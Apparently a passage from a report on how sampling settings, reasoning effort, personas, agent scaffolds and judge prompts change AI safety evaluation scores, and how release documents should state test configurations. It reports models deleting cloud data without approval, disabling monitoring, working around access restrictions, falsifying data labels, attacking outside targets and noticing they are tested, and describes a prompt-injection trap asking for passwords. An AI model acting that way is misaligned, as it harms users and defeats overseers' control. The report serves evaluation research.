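A model can also check its own answer partway through. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) does this by reinserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The activations at this marker strongly indicate whether the model classifies the text as harmful, and reinserting it can trigger a refusal even after a compliant opening. This addresses the dependence on first tokens, but it can only help where the model detects the harm.

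### Removing the setting

Developers can also stop offering a setting, as Anthropic did with temperature and the reasoning toggle in Claude Fable 5.2. Its predecessor accepted only a temperature of 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Google Cloud states that nobody can turn off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, a feature that lets an operator write the beginning of the model's answer. Because the rest of an answer depends so much on its opening, this may matter more for safety than locking the temperature, which still leaves sampling random.

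Even when reasoning is always enabled, a model may vary when and how much it reasons. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5, this was true of that earlier model, which also always had reasoning enabled. Turning reasoning on or off therefore can't explain why Fable 5 handled self-harm conversations so much better with the app's system prompt, although the prompt could have changed how much the model reasoned. Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, so a persona prompt could in effect have switched its reasoning off.

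Fable 5.2 is harder to stop from reasoning through instructions in the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that telling the model not to reason didn't stop it at medium effort or above. This makes answers to easy requests slower and more expensive. At high effort, the model reasons before almost every reply, even to a greeting, and can run out of tokens before it starts its answer if the length limit is tight.

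Operators also lose some control over the format of an answer when they can't write its opening, and they can't lower the temperature to make answers more predictable. They can still choose among five effort levels, write the system prompt and assign a persona. Without these options, operators would have much less reason to build a product on the model, so developers have to keep them and make safety behaviour hold across them.

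## How much of the measured difference comes from the test itself?

The test itself can account for a difference of more than 20 percentage points, as large as many effects attributed to personas or reasoning. In one experiment, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the responses were the same. Shifts that large come mostly from borderline requests, though, and they are a bigger problem for comparing studies than for comparing two configurations within one study.

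### How a score can change when safety doesn't

Suppose an operator gives an assistant a pirate persona. By default, the assistant refuses a harmful request with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". As a pirate, it refuses with "Arr, ye'll get no poison from me". A judge that relies on familiar refusal phrases may miss the second refusal, which could make the persona seem to weaken refusals even though the model refused both times.

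In practice, a response's style can lead automated judges to miss harmful responses or to flag harmless ones. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four automated judges on responses that a model had rewritten as stories. The rewriting hardly affected human judgements, but three of the four judges missed more of the harmful responses. The share missed by the judge that comes with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose by 24 percentage points. Suppose a judge flags no harmless responses but misses 10% of harmful ones in plain prose and 34% in stories. If a model writes plain prose in its default mode and stories in its creative mode, and half of its responses are harmful in each, the judge will label 45% of the default responses and 33% of the creative ones as harmful.

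Role-play can produce the opposite error. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese prompts, and one, PolyGuard, flagged as unsafe nearly all the safe responses to several kinds of role-based prompt. A tester who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a persona had made a model less safe. Li and colleagues' persona study had a milder version of this problem, since many of the responses to violent requests that were labelled "unsafe" were refusals.

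A response's tone can also affect how judges rate it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two models gave safer responses. Adding an apology to one model's responses shifted the result by more than two points for nine judges, and by over ten points for some. Judges that agreed more with human raters weren't reliably harder to sway. Newer judges may be less sensitive to tone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that most of the eight they tested barely reacted to a change of tone alone, although two changed about 2% of their verdicts.

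A judge can also fail to change its verdict when it should. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) reports that 13 judges rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions. Such a judge might mark a full answer about painkiller overdoses as harmful even in a hospital tool, and so count an intended difference in behaviour as a failure.

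Garbled text causes a different problem, because the usual labels don't fit it. If high temperatures produce more nonsense and the judge labels it a refusal, the model will look safer as its output gets worse. This could have happened in Larsen's runs at temperature 1, but Larsen didn't measure coherence.

### Twelve versions of the same instructions

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge's instructions. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the responses under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether they told the judge to check a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave it an expert persona. Each of the four combinations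 had three wordings.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Small changes of wording in the judge's prompt caused most of the variation. Two versions both told the judge that it was an expert and should work claim by claim. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 13.3% with the version that called the judge "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% with the one that called it "a seasoned content safety specialist". A reader of the two prompts wouldn't expect this gap, and Zhang doesn't have a tested explanation for it.

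The harmful rate for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench, varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Without copyright requests, the average rate for the six models could have varied by only about 3.5 points. Larsen's unstable prompts were also mostly about copyright, so models and judges both seem to be inconsistent on this kind of request.

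Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is right. The true rate for DeepSeek could be near either end of the range, or outside it.

#### Compared with the effects of settings

The change for DeepSeek is about as large as the average effect of a persona on the most affected model in Li and colleagues' study, and much larger than the effect of ordinary sampling settings. The table gives the smallest and largest change among the models in each study.

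| What changed | Study | Change in the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's instructions | Zhang | 2 to 24 points |
| Temperature and top-p | Zhang, Patel and colleagues | 0.3 to 2.5 points |
| Reasoning toggle, three Qwen3 models | Mao and colleagues | 3 to 11 points |
| Persona, average of 24 | Li and colleagues | 14 to 25 points |
| Claude's app prompt, single requests | Anthropic | 1 to 3 points |
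| Claude's app prompt, self-harm conversations | Anthropic | 21 to 38 points |

Subtracting the first row from the others would be wrong, because it compares the strictest and most lenient of 12 judge instructions, while each of the other studies normally used one judge with one set of instructions for all its configurations. A strict judge would raise the harmful rate both with and without a persona, so much of the effect would cancel out in the difference between the two rates.

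The effect of the instructions wouldn't cancel completely, because it wasn't the same for every model. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one version of the instructions and 32 points above under another. The gap between two configurations could widen in the same way if one produced more borderline answers. Zhang didn't vary the configuration, so we don't know how often this happens.

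The ranking of models was fairly stable. DeepSeek was reliably the least safe and MiniMax close to the safest, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often swapped places.

### Direct use against agent scaffolds

The largest study of how a test's design interacts with a model's configuration is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A scaffold is software that puts a model through several steps before returning an answer. Gringras tested six models from February 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

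- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first one's answer, which the first can then revise once.
- In map-reduce, one call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether models refuse harmful requests but answer benign ones. The analysis included 60,112 scored responses. The table gives the share of safe or correct responses in direct use, and the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

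| Benchmark | Direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusal decisions | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Overall, ReAct and the critic stayed within the two-point margin Gringras set in advance, and map-reduce caused about one extra failure in every 14 questions. But the critic's overall figure combines a large loss on bias with a gain on misconceptions.

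The critic scaffold's lower safety score on the bias benchmark may reflect excessive caution rather than more bias. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions with a clear answer in the text, but rose slightly on questions the text doesn't settle, where the unbiased answer is "unknown". In a follow-up experiment, models told to check aggressively for bias answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions with a clear answer, up from 9.4%.

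#### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. In map-reduce, each worker sees only its own sub-question, and the first call usually left out the answer options. When Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold, 75 had visible options at the start, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls included any of those options. The workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final call, which had the full question again, used their answers to choose an option.

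Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct use | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
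| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the answer options recovered about 90% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama. Nearly all of Opus's apparent decline in safety therefore came from how the scaffold passed on the question. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery. Anyone who runs multiple-choice questions through this scaffold will get the worse answers, but the drop is poor evidence that the model would behave worse in an ordinary conversation.

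#### Multiple choice or open-ended

To measure the effect of question format on its own, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Format moved the scores on the three safety benchmarks by about 5 to 20 points:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
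| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The models scored higher on safety when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple choice, but lower on general knowledge, where a list of options can help them recall the answer. Format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led on multiple choice, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led on open-ended questions, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

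These gaps reflect changes in both the answers and the scoring. A program scored the multiple-choice version by reading the chosen letter, while a model judged the open-ended answers and may have been more lenient. The same uncertainty applies to any comparison between an app that returns a category label and one that returns prose.

#### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The sycophancy questions describe a user with certain views and then ask for the model's opinion. With map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average over five models hardly changed.

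One possible reason is that the sub-questions sometimes repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's did so for half of the questions and Llama's for about a quarter. When Opus's sub-questions did this, it resisted the user's view only 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. But Gringras found this pattern after the fact, and DeepSeek, whose sub-questions repeated the user's views most often, lost only 4.2 points.

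Llama's gain may not reflect better judgement either. On a question with two options, a model choosing at random would resist the user half the time, so anything that made Llama's answers more random would raise its score from 11% towards 50%. Randomness can't explain Opus's fall, because its score moved further from 50%.

#### The author's caveats

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions, which could favour or disadvantage Opus.

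The scaffolds were simple and had no web search or other outside tools, so products may behave differently. The benchmarks don't cover help with weapons, hacking or deliberate deception. Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explained 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold. This is less striking than it sounds because the benchmarks differ in what they measure and how hard they are. The study gives little support for combining the four benchmarks into one safety score.

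### Separating a real change from an artefact

Testers first need to send the same prompts in every configuration, with the same answer format and length limit, and repeat each one. They also need a fixed rule for unreadable answers. Gringras counted them as unsafe and found that Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice questions under map-reduce. Excluding the unreadable answers reduced the loss to 10.7 points.

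A judge should not know which configuration produced a response. Gringras removed traces of the scaffold before judging, but a persona is harder to hide because its style, such as a pirate's voice, reveals it. Testers can instead rewrite some default responses in the persona's style, confirm that the content is unchanged, and have the judge label them again. Any change in the labels then comes from the judge.

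People should also read a sample of responses from each configuration without knowing which configuration produced them. A second model is a weaker check because two models can make the same mistakes. In Gringras's study, two model judges agreed on about 95% of refusal labels, but no human re-scored the responses blind. Reading the raw text from a side experiment did reveal that the scoring program had mistaken the "I" in "I can determine that..." for an answer letter, which created most of a 48-point gap between two scaffolds.

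After these checks have dealt with measurement errors, testers still have to decide whether a small remaining difference matters. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't settle this, since a small test can easily miss a large effect. Testers can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. They choose a margin in advance, say two points either way, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the configurations count as equivalent.

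These invented results compare a default assistant with a persona, using separate prompts for each:

| Responses per configuration | Harmful, default | Harmful, persona | Difference in points (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 6% | +1 (−2.7 to +4.7) | Undecided |
| 5,000 | 5% | 6% | +1 (+0.3 to +1.7) | Equivalent |
| 5,000 | 5% | 8% | +3 (+2.2 to +3.8) | Too different |

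The first two rows have the same rates, but only the larger test can rule out a difference of more than two points. The difference in the second row is also statistically significant, so the persona probably does make the assistant slightly worse, but by less than the tester decided would matter. ReAct's overall result followed the same pattern, with an interval from −1.2 to −0.3. Using the same prompts in both configurations usually narrows the interval, so the test needs fewer responses.

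A result that meets the two-point margin overall may not meet it on every benchmark. Only 4 of Gringras's 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use on a single benchmark did. The margin also has to suit the starting rate. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, a rise to 2.5% could pass a two-point test, even though users would get two and a half times as many harmful answers.

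## Which settings do developers test, and how should an evaluation cover the rest?

Developers usually publish safety scores for only one or two configurations, or for a mixture of several, and their choices differ. OpenAI tested its August 2026 ChatGPT models for safety at the lowest reasoning effort, while Anthropic combines results with reasoning on and off. Covering every configuration could easily take hundreds of thousands of responses. A well-chosen sixth of those responses can cover every pair of settings, but even a perfect score wouldn't rule out rare failures.

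### OpenAI: low effort for safety, high effort for ability

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that ChatGPT switched to in August, has the clearest published rule for choosing test settings. OpenAI ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort the product offers, because most people use the models at that setting. It ran capability tests at maximum effort to find the limit of what the models can do.

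A safety score measured at low effort is a conservative estimate only if reasoning makes the model safer, as it seemed to in the multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. In that case, users who choose more effort should get a safer model than the one OpenAI tested. But if reasoning makes the model more willing to help with harm, as in Mao and colleagues' Qwen3 tests, the lowest effort gives the best score. Paying ChatGPT users can adjust effort with a slider, so some of them use levels that the safety scores don't cover.

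OpenAI's findings suggest that high effort can be a weak point too. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes simulated coding work in which GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects that this is partly due to the new model's persistence at the highest effort levels, which OpenAI staff commonly use. Testing only at low effort could miss this behaviour.

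OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports several results at maximum effort. In one test, the model ran into a warning or an access restriction while working. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

At maximum effort, the model may be more likely to notice that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at extra-high effort and 50.6% at maximum. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results at maximum effort are harder to trust.

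To judge the risk of misuse, people also need to know whether a model will help with something dangerous in the configuration where it is most able to. The August tests measured willingness at low effort and ability at high effort, so they don't show this. In July, OpenAI published capability results as curves over several effort levels. Similar curves for harmless responses and over-refusal would provide much of the missing information.

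Developers sometimes argue that safety results from one setting apply to another, rather than repeating every test. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation while it answers. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's and tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could matter. This saves a lot of work, but it depends on predicting correctly where a setting will cause problems. In Li and colleagues' study, adding "calm" to a kind and careful persona undermined refusals more than most people would have predicted.

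### Anthropic: two modes in one number

Anthropic's API scores for Claude Opus 5 combine runs with reasoning on and off. Suppose a model responds safely to 96% of harmful requests, with half the runs in each mode. It could have scored 96% in both modes, or 99% in one and 93% in the other. In the second case, an operator who uses only the weaker mode gets seven harmful answers per hundred harmful requests, not the four implied by the combined score. That score is accurate only for operators who split their requests between the modes as the test did. Anthropic already runs both modes, so it could publish separate scores without extra testing.

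The combined scores also make it harder to compare models. For models that always reason, such as Fable 5, Anthropic reports only that mode. Opus 5's API score combines results with and without reasoning, so the 0.6-point difference between its score and Fable 5's on harmful requests could be due to the modes rather than the models.

Anthropic also tests some hostile configurations. For Claude Sonnet 5, it measured how easily a harmful system prompt or a prefilled opening could make the model misbehave. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on both, although it improved on most other alignment measures. An average over all the measures would probably have hidden the decline.

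Anthropic, much like OpenAI, tries to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous biological abilities. It tested several versions of Opus 5, including one without the usual harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test.

### What official guidance asks for

Under official guidance, tests should be realistic, but developers mostly choose the settings. Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers testing for the most severe risks should match the tools and software the model is expected to be used with, and try as hard to draw out dangerous behaviour as a relevant attacker would.

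The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is also voluntary. It calls for measurements under conditions similar to deployment, and for a record of how far the results generalise. Neither document lists temperatures, personas or effort levels to test. OpenAI could defend its low-effort rule as matching typical use and its high-effort rule as matching how a determined attacker would use the model, but neither rule covers both cases.

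### Coding tools that change the settings

Even a careful report can describe settings that a product doesn't use. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with up to five coding tools, which let a model edit files and run commands. They chose baseline settings for each model and recorded the requests each tool sent. Only the simplest tool, Mini-SWE-agent, used the baseline settings. The other four, Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi, used their own.

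| Model | Baseline | What other tools did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium effort | Codex asked for low effort |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Temperature 0.6 | All four sent no temperature, so the server used 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Temperature 0.6 | All four sent no temperature, so the server used 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning off | Claude Code asked for reasoning at high effort |

A safety score for GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort therefore doesn't cover the version of Codex in this study. A user could easily miss the difference, since the model's name is the same.

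The benchmark has 212 software tasks, each with a trap. In one, a tool's description tells the model to send the tool the computer's private settings, including passwords, along with an ordinary query. Programs check files and server records to see whether harm occurred. Feng and colleagues ran each task four times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm. They included only tasks whose harmless version the model completed every time, so that a model wouldn't seem safe just because it was incompetent.

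GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex. It passed 96.2% of harmless tasks in both. Codex left temperature unset, but that alone can't explain its higher harm rate, because the other three tools also left it unset and had rates of 43% to 46%. Feng and colleagues suggest that instructions to keep working can weaken safety. Codex includes an instruction to continue until the request is completely resolved, while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi do not.

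One of their examples supports this. Kimi K3, working in Codex, recognised that a requested change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but went ahead because its instructions said to work without asking for approval. In another run with the same tool, it decided that those instructions didn't override its safety judgement, and stopped. The tool's wording and chance both seem to have affected what the model did.

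The comparison can't show how much each setting contributed, because the tools differ in several ways. Feng and colleagues also turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.8 in Mini-SWE-agent. The share of harmful runs fell from 27% to 23%, but the temperature had also changed, so either change could have caused the drop.

A tool can discard a model's reasoning without the user noticing. When the researchers connected GPT-5.5 to Claude Code, the model returned its reasoning in encrypted blocks that the tool was supposed to send back with later requests. Claude Code sent back none of the 12 blocks they checked. The visible conversation was intact, but the model couldn't continue its earlier reasoning. The researchers left such pairings out of the main results, so anyone who uses one has a configuration that the published scores don't cover.

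### The size of the problem

Suppose an operator wants to test four temperatures, three effort levels, ten personas and two surfaces. The number of configurations is

4 × 3 × 10 × 2 = 240

With 500 prompts and five samples of each, every configuration needs 2,500 responses, and the whole test needs 600,000. Larsen's four-model study of random sampling used 70,080. Generating 600,000 short chat answers is expensive but possible. Coding tasks take much longer. The median run in Feng and colleagues' study took 185 seconds, and at that speed 600,000 runs would take about 31,000 hours of running time.

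Some combinations may not exist. If the developer has locked the temperature, the 240 configurations fall to 60. The operator can also drop personas that the product will never use. If the remaining number is still too large, the operator has to choose a plan:

| Plan | Configurations | Responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every combination | 240 | 600,000 | Cost |
| Change one setting at a time | 16 | 40,000 | Misses most combined effects |
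| Cover every pair of values | 40 | 100,000 | Can miss effects that need three settings |
| Search briefly, then retest the worst 24 | 240, then 24 | 84,000 | Can drop a bad configuration too early |

#### One setting at a time

The smallest test plan starts from a default configuration and changes one setting at a time. With three other temperatures, two other effort levels, nine other personas and one other surface, that makes 16 configurations including the default. Any difference from the default is easy to attribute because only one setting has changed.

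The weakness is interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. These harmful response rates are invented:

| | Ordinary system prompt | System prompt that demands persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 1% | 2% |
| High effort | 2% | 12% |

A tester who starts from the top-left cell and makes each change separately would see the rate rise by one percentage point each time, and might expect about 3% from both together. Only a test of that combination would show the actual figure of 12%. The example is invented, but OpenAI found something similar when it linked GPT-5.6 Sol's unwanted actions to high effort and saw that the effects could be stronger with system prompts that emphasise persistence.

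The effect of a setting can also depend on the model. OpenAI tested several models on office tasks with and without instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation. The instructions reduced bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. An operator who had measured the benefit on the older model would have greatly overestimated it for the newer one. Screening results therefore need rechecking after a model upgrade.

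#### Covering every pair

A fractional design tests a planned subset of the combinations. One useful version includes every pair of values from different settings at least once. In the example, the tester combines each of the ten personas with each of the four temperatures, which makes 40 configurations. The tester then gives each configuration one of the three effort levels and one of the two surfaces, chosen so that every remaining pair, such as a persona and an effort level, also appears at least once.

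If a careless persona is dangerous only at low effort, this plan will test that combination, but it might miss a failure that also requires a particular app. The plan tests each persona with each temperature only once, so a poor result for "pirate at temperature 1" could come from the effort level or app used in that run. To find the cause, the tester has to vary those settings separately.

Evaluators can also save runs by repeating each task fewer times. Across all their combinations of models and tools, Feng and colleagues found harm in 46.0% of cases with a single run of each task. A second run added 5.0 percentage points, a third 2.4 and a fourth 1.6. When the budget is tight, testing another prompt or configuration will often reveal more than another repeat. Repeats are still necessary to measure how often a particular prompt fails and to find rare failures.

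### Weighting by use

A tester can also give common configurations more weight. If *w* is the share of use that a configuration receives and *r* is its harmful response rate, the overall rate is

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ

where the sum runs over all configurations. Suppose the default assistant handles 95% of the harmful requests and helps with 0.5% of them, while a companion persona handles the other 5% and helps with 10%. The overall rate is just under 1%, which might look acceptable. But slightly more than half of the harmful answers come from the companion persona. Testers should publish the separate rates along with the average.

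OpenAI estimates an average of this kind with a method it calls deployment simulation. For the July system card, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each. An automated system then labelled the replies. The sample's mix of reasoning efforts roughly matched real use, so more common settings counted for more. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy, or about 860 in ten million.

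To check the method, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the estimates with what had happened. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting finished work. If the error of 1.2 applied to the harassment estimate, the true figure would be about 7 to 10 per 100,000.

Estimates from different releases aren't necessarily comparable. In March, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. The July figure is less than a fifth of that, but OpenAI changed the simulation significantly in between, so the drop may reflect a better model or a difference in how violations are counted.

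Estimates from real use can also disagree with results from deliberately hard tests. In the August release, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in hard simulated conversations about self-harm, down from 0.967 for the model it was replacing. But OpenAI saw no increase in bad self-harm responses in an online experiment with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated conversations may have been unrealistic. Or the failures may be real but too rare for the online experiment to detect, though they would still matter to the people affected.

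Weighting by use has several limitations. The July simulation covered only text conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It also replaced only the last reply, so it couldn't show how a whole conversation with the new model would have developed. A new persona or app has no past conversations to sample.

### Searching for the worst configuration

To assess the risk from determined attackers, the tester needs to find the weakest configuration. One way is to test all 240 briefly, with a single response to each of 100 prompts, and then collect the full 2,500 responses from each of the worst 24. The first stage takes 24,000 responses and the second 60,000.

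The first stage will exaggerate how bad the worst configurations are. Suppose all 240 configurations give harmful answers 2% of the time. If the results are independent, the worst of the 240 scores would typically be about 7% by luck. The second stage should therefore use new prompts, and the published rate should come only from that stage. A bad configuration can also score well in the first stage by luck, so it helps to retest a few personas that seem risky for other reasons, whatever they scored.

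Test prompts can also adapt. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, an automated attacker changes its strategy in response to the model's answers. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts, so its score cannot rise as *n* increases. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the developer states how many attempts the attacker had.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured how often attacks succeed when they are hidden in material the model reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the 8.5% with another model's rate after one attempt would exaggerate Astra's vulnerability relative to that model.

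An adaptive search is good at finding failures, but it can't estimate how common they are because it concentrates on the settings where they are most likely. A sensible evaluation would test a planned subset of settings for broad coverage, use an adaptive search to find weak points, and report the two results separately.

### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a configuration produces no harmful answers in 500 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is

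(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰

If the true failure rate is about 0.6%, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 independent trials is 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so testers who see none usually report 0.6% as the upper limit. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

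This limit assumes that the trials are independent. If the 500 trials are 100 prompts sampled five times each, and the model's failures are concentrated on a few kinds of request, the repeats add little information about requests outside the test. In the extreme case where every repeat of a prompt gives the same result, the test has only 100 independent trials and the limit is about 3%.

Pooling trials from different configurations can also mislead. If each of 240 configurations has 500 trials with no failures, the total is 120,000 trials, and the upper limit on the *average* failure rate is 0.0025%. But if one configuration failed 0.6% of the time and the others never failed, the average would still be 0.0025%. To be 95% confident about all 240 configurations at once, the tester would have to raise the limit for each one to about 1.7%.

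A test of this size can miss a rare failure. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). At that rate, a test with 500 runs would have missed this 43% of the time. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, so the upper limit on the failure rate for that version is about 0.015%. That limit doesn't apply to the version without the explanation, where the observed rate was more than ten times as high.

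The same model can pass one safety test and fail a similar one. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never attacked planted systems outside its assigned cybersecurity task, though OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. The drop shows how much one change to the instructions can matter, but the results may overstate what Astra would do to real targets, because it often considered that the challenges might be simulated.

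### What a release document should state

Readers can judge how far a result extends only if they know what the developer ran. For each safety score, a release document should give:

- The exact model version. When ChatGPT received the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's coding product still used the July version under the same name.
- The temperature, reasoning effort, system prompt and surface. These should come from the requests that the software sent, because a tool may have changed what the tester chose.
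- Separate scores for each reasoning mode and effort level, with the over-refusal rate beside each harmless response rate.
- Whether filters and other production safeguards were on, and whether a fallback model wrote any of the answers.
- The number of prompts and the number of repeats, as separate figures. "2,500 responses" could mean 2,500 different requests or 50 requests sampled 50 times.
- The judge, its instructions and the rule for unreadable answers.
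- How the developer chose the configurations. A worst score from three hand-picked settings is much weaker evidence than one from a broad search.
- The configurations that the developer offers but didn't test, and the reason for expecting similar results there. If the reason is an equivalence test on a few examples, the document should give the margin.

For instance, a developer could report that a model gave harmful answers to 1.2% of 500 requests at low effort and 0.8% at high effort, with five samples per request, at temperature 1, through the API, with no system prompt and filters off. It could add that it hadn't tested personas. An operator building a companionship app would then know that the score doesn't cover the app's most important setting, its persona.

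Developers also need to update the document when they find that they tested with the wrong settings. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the original test with the wrong configuration.
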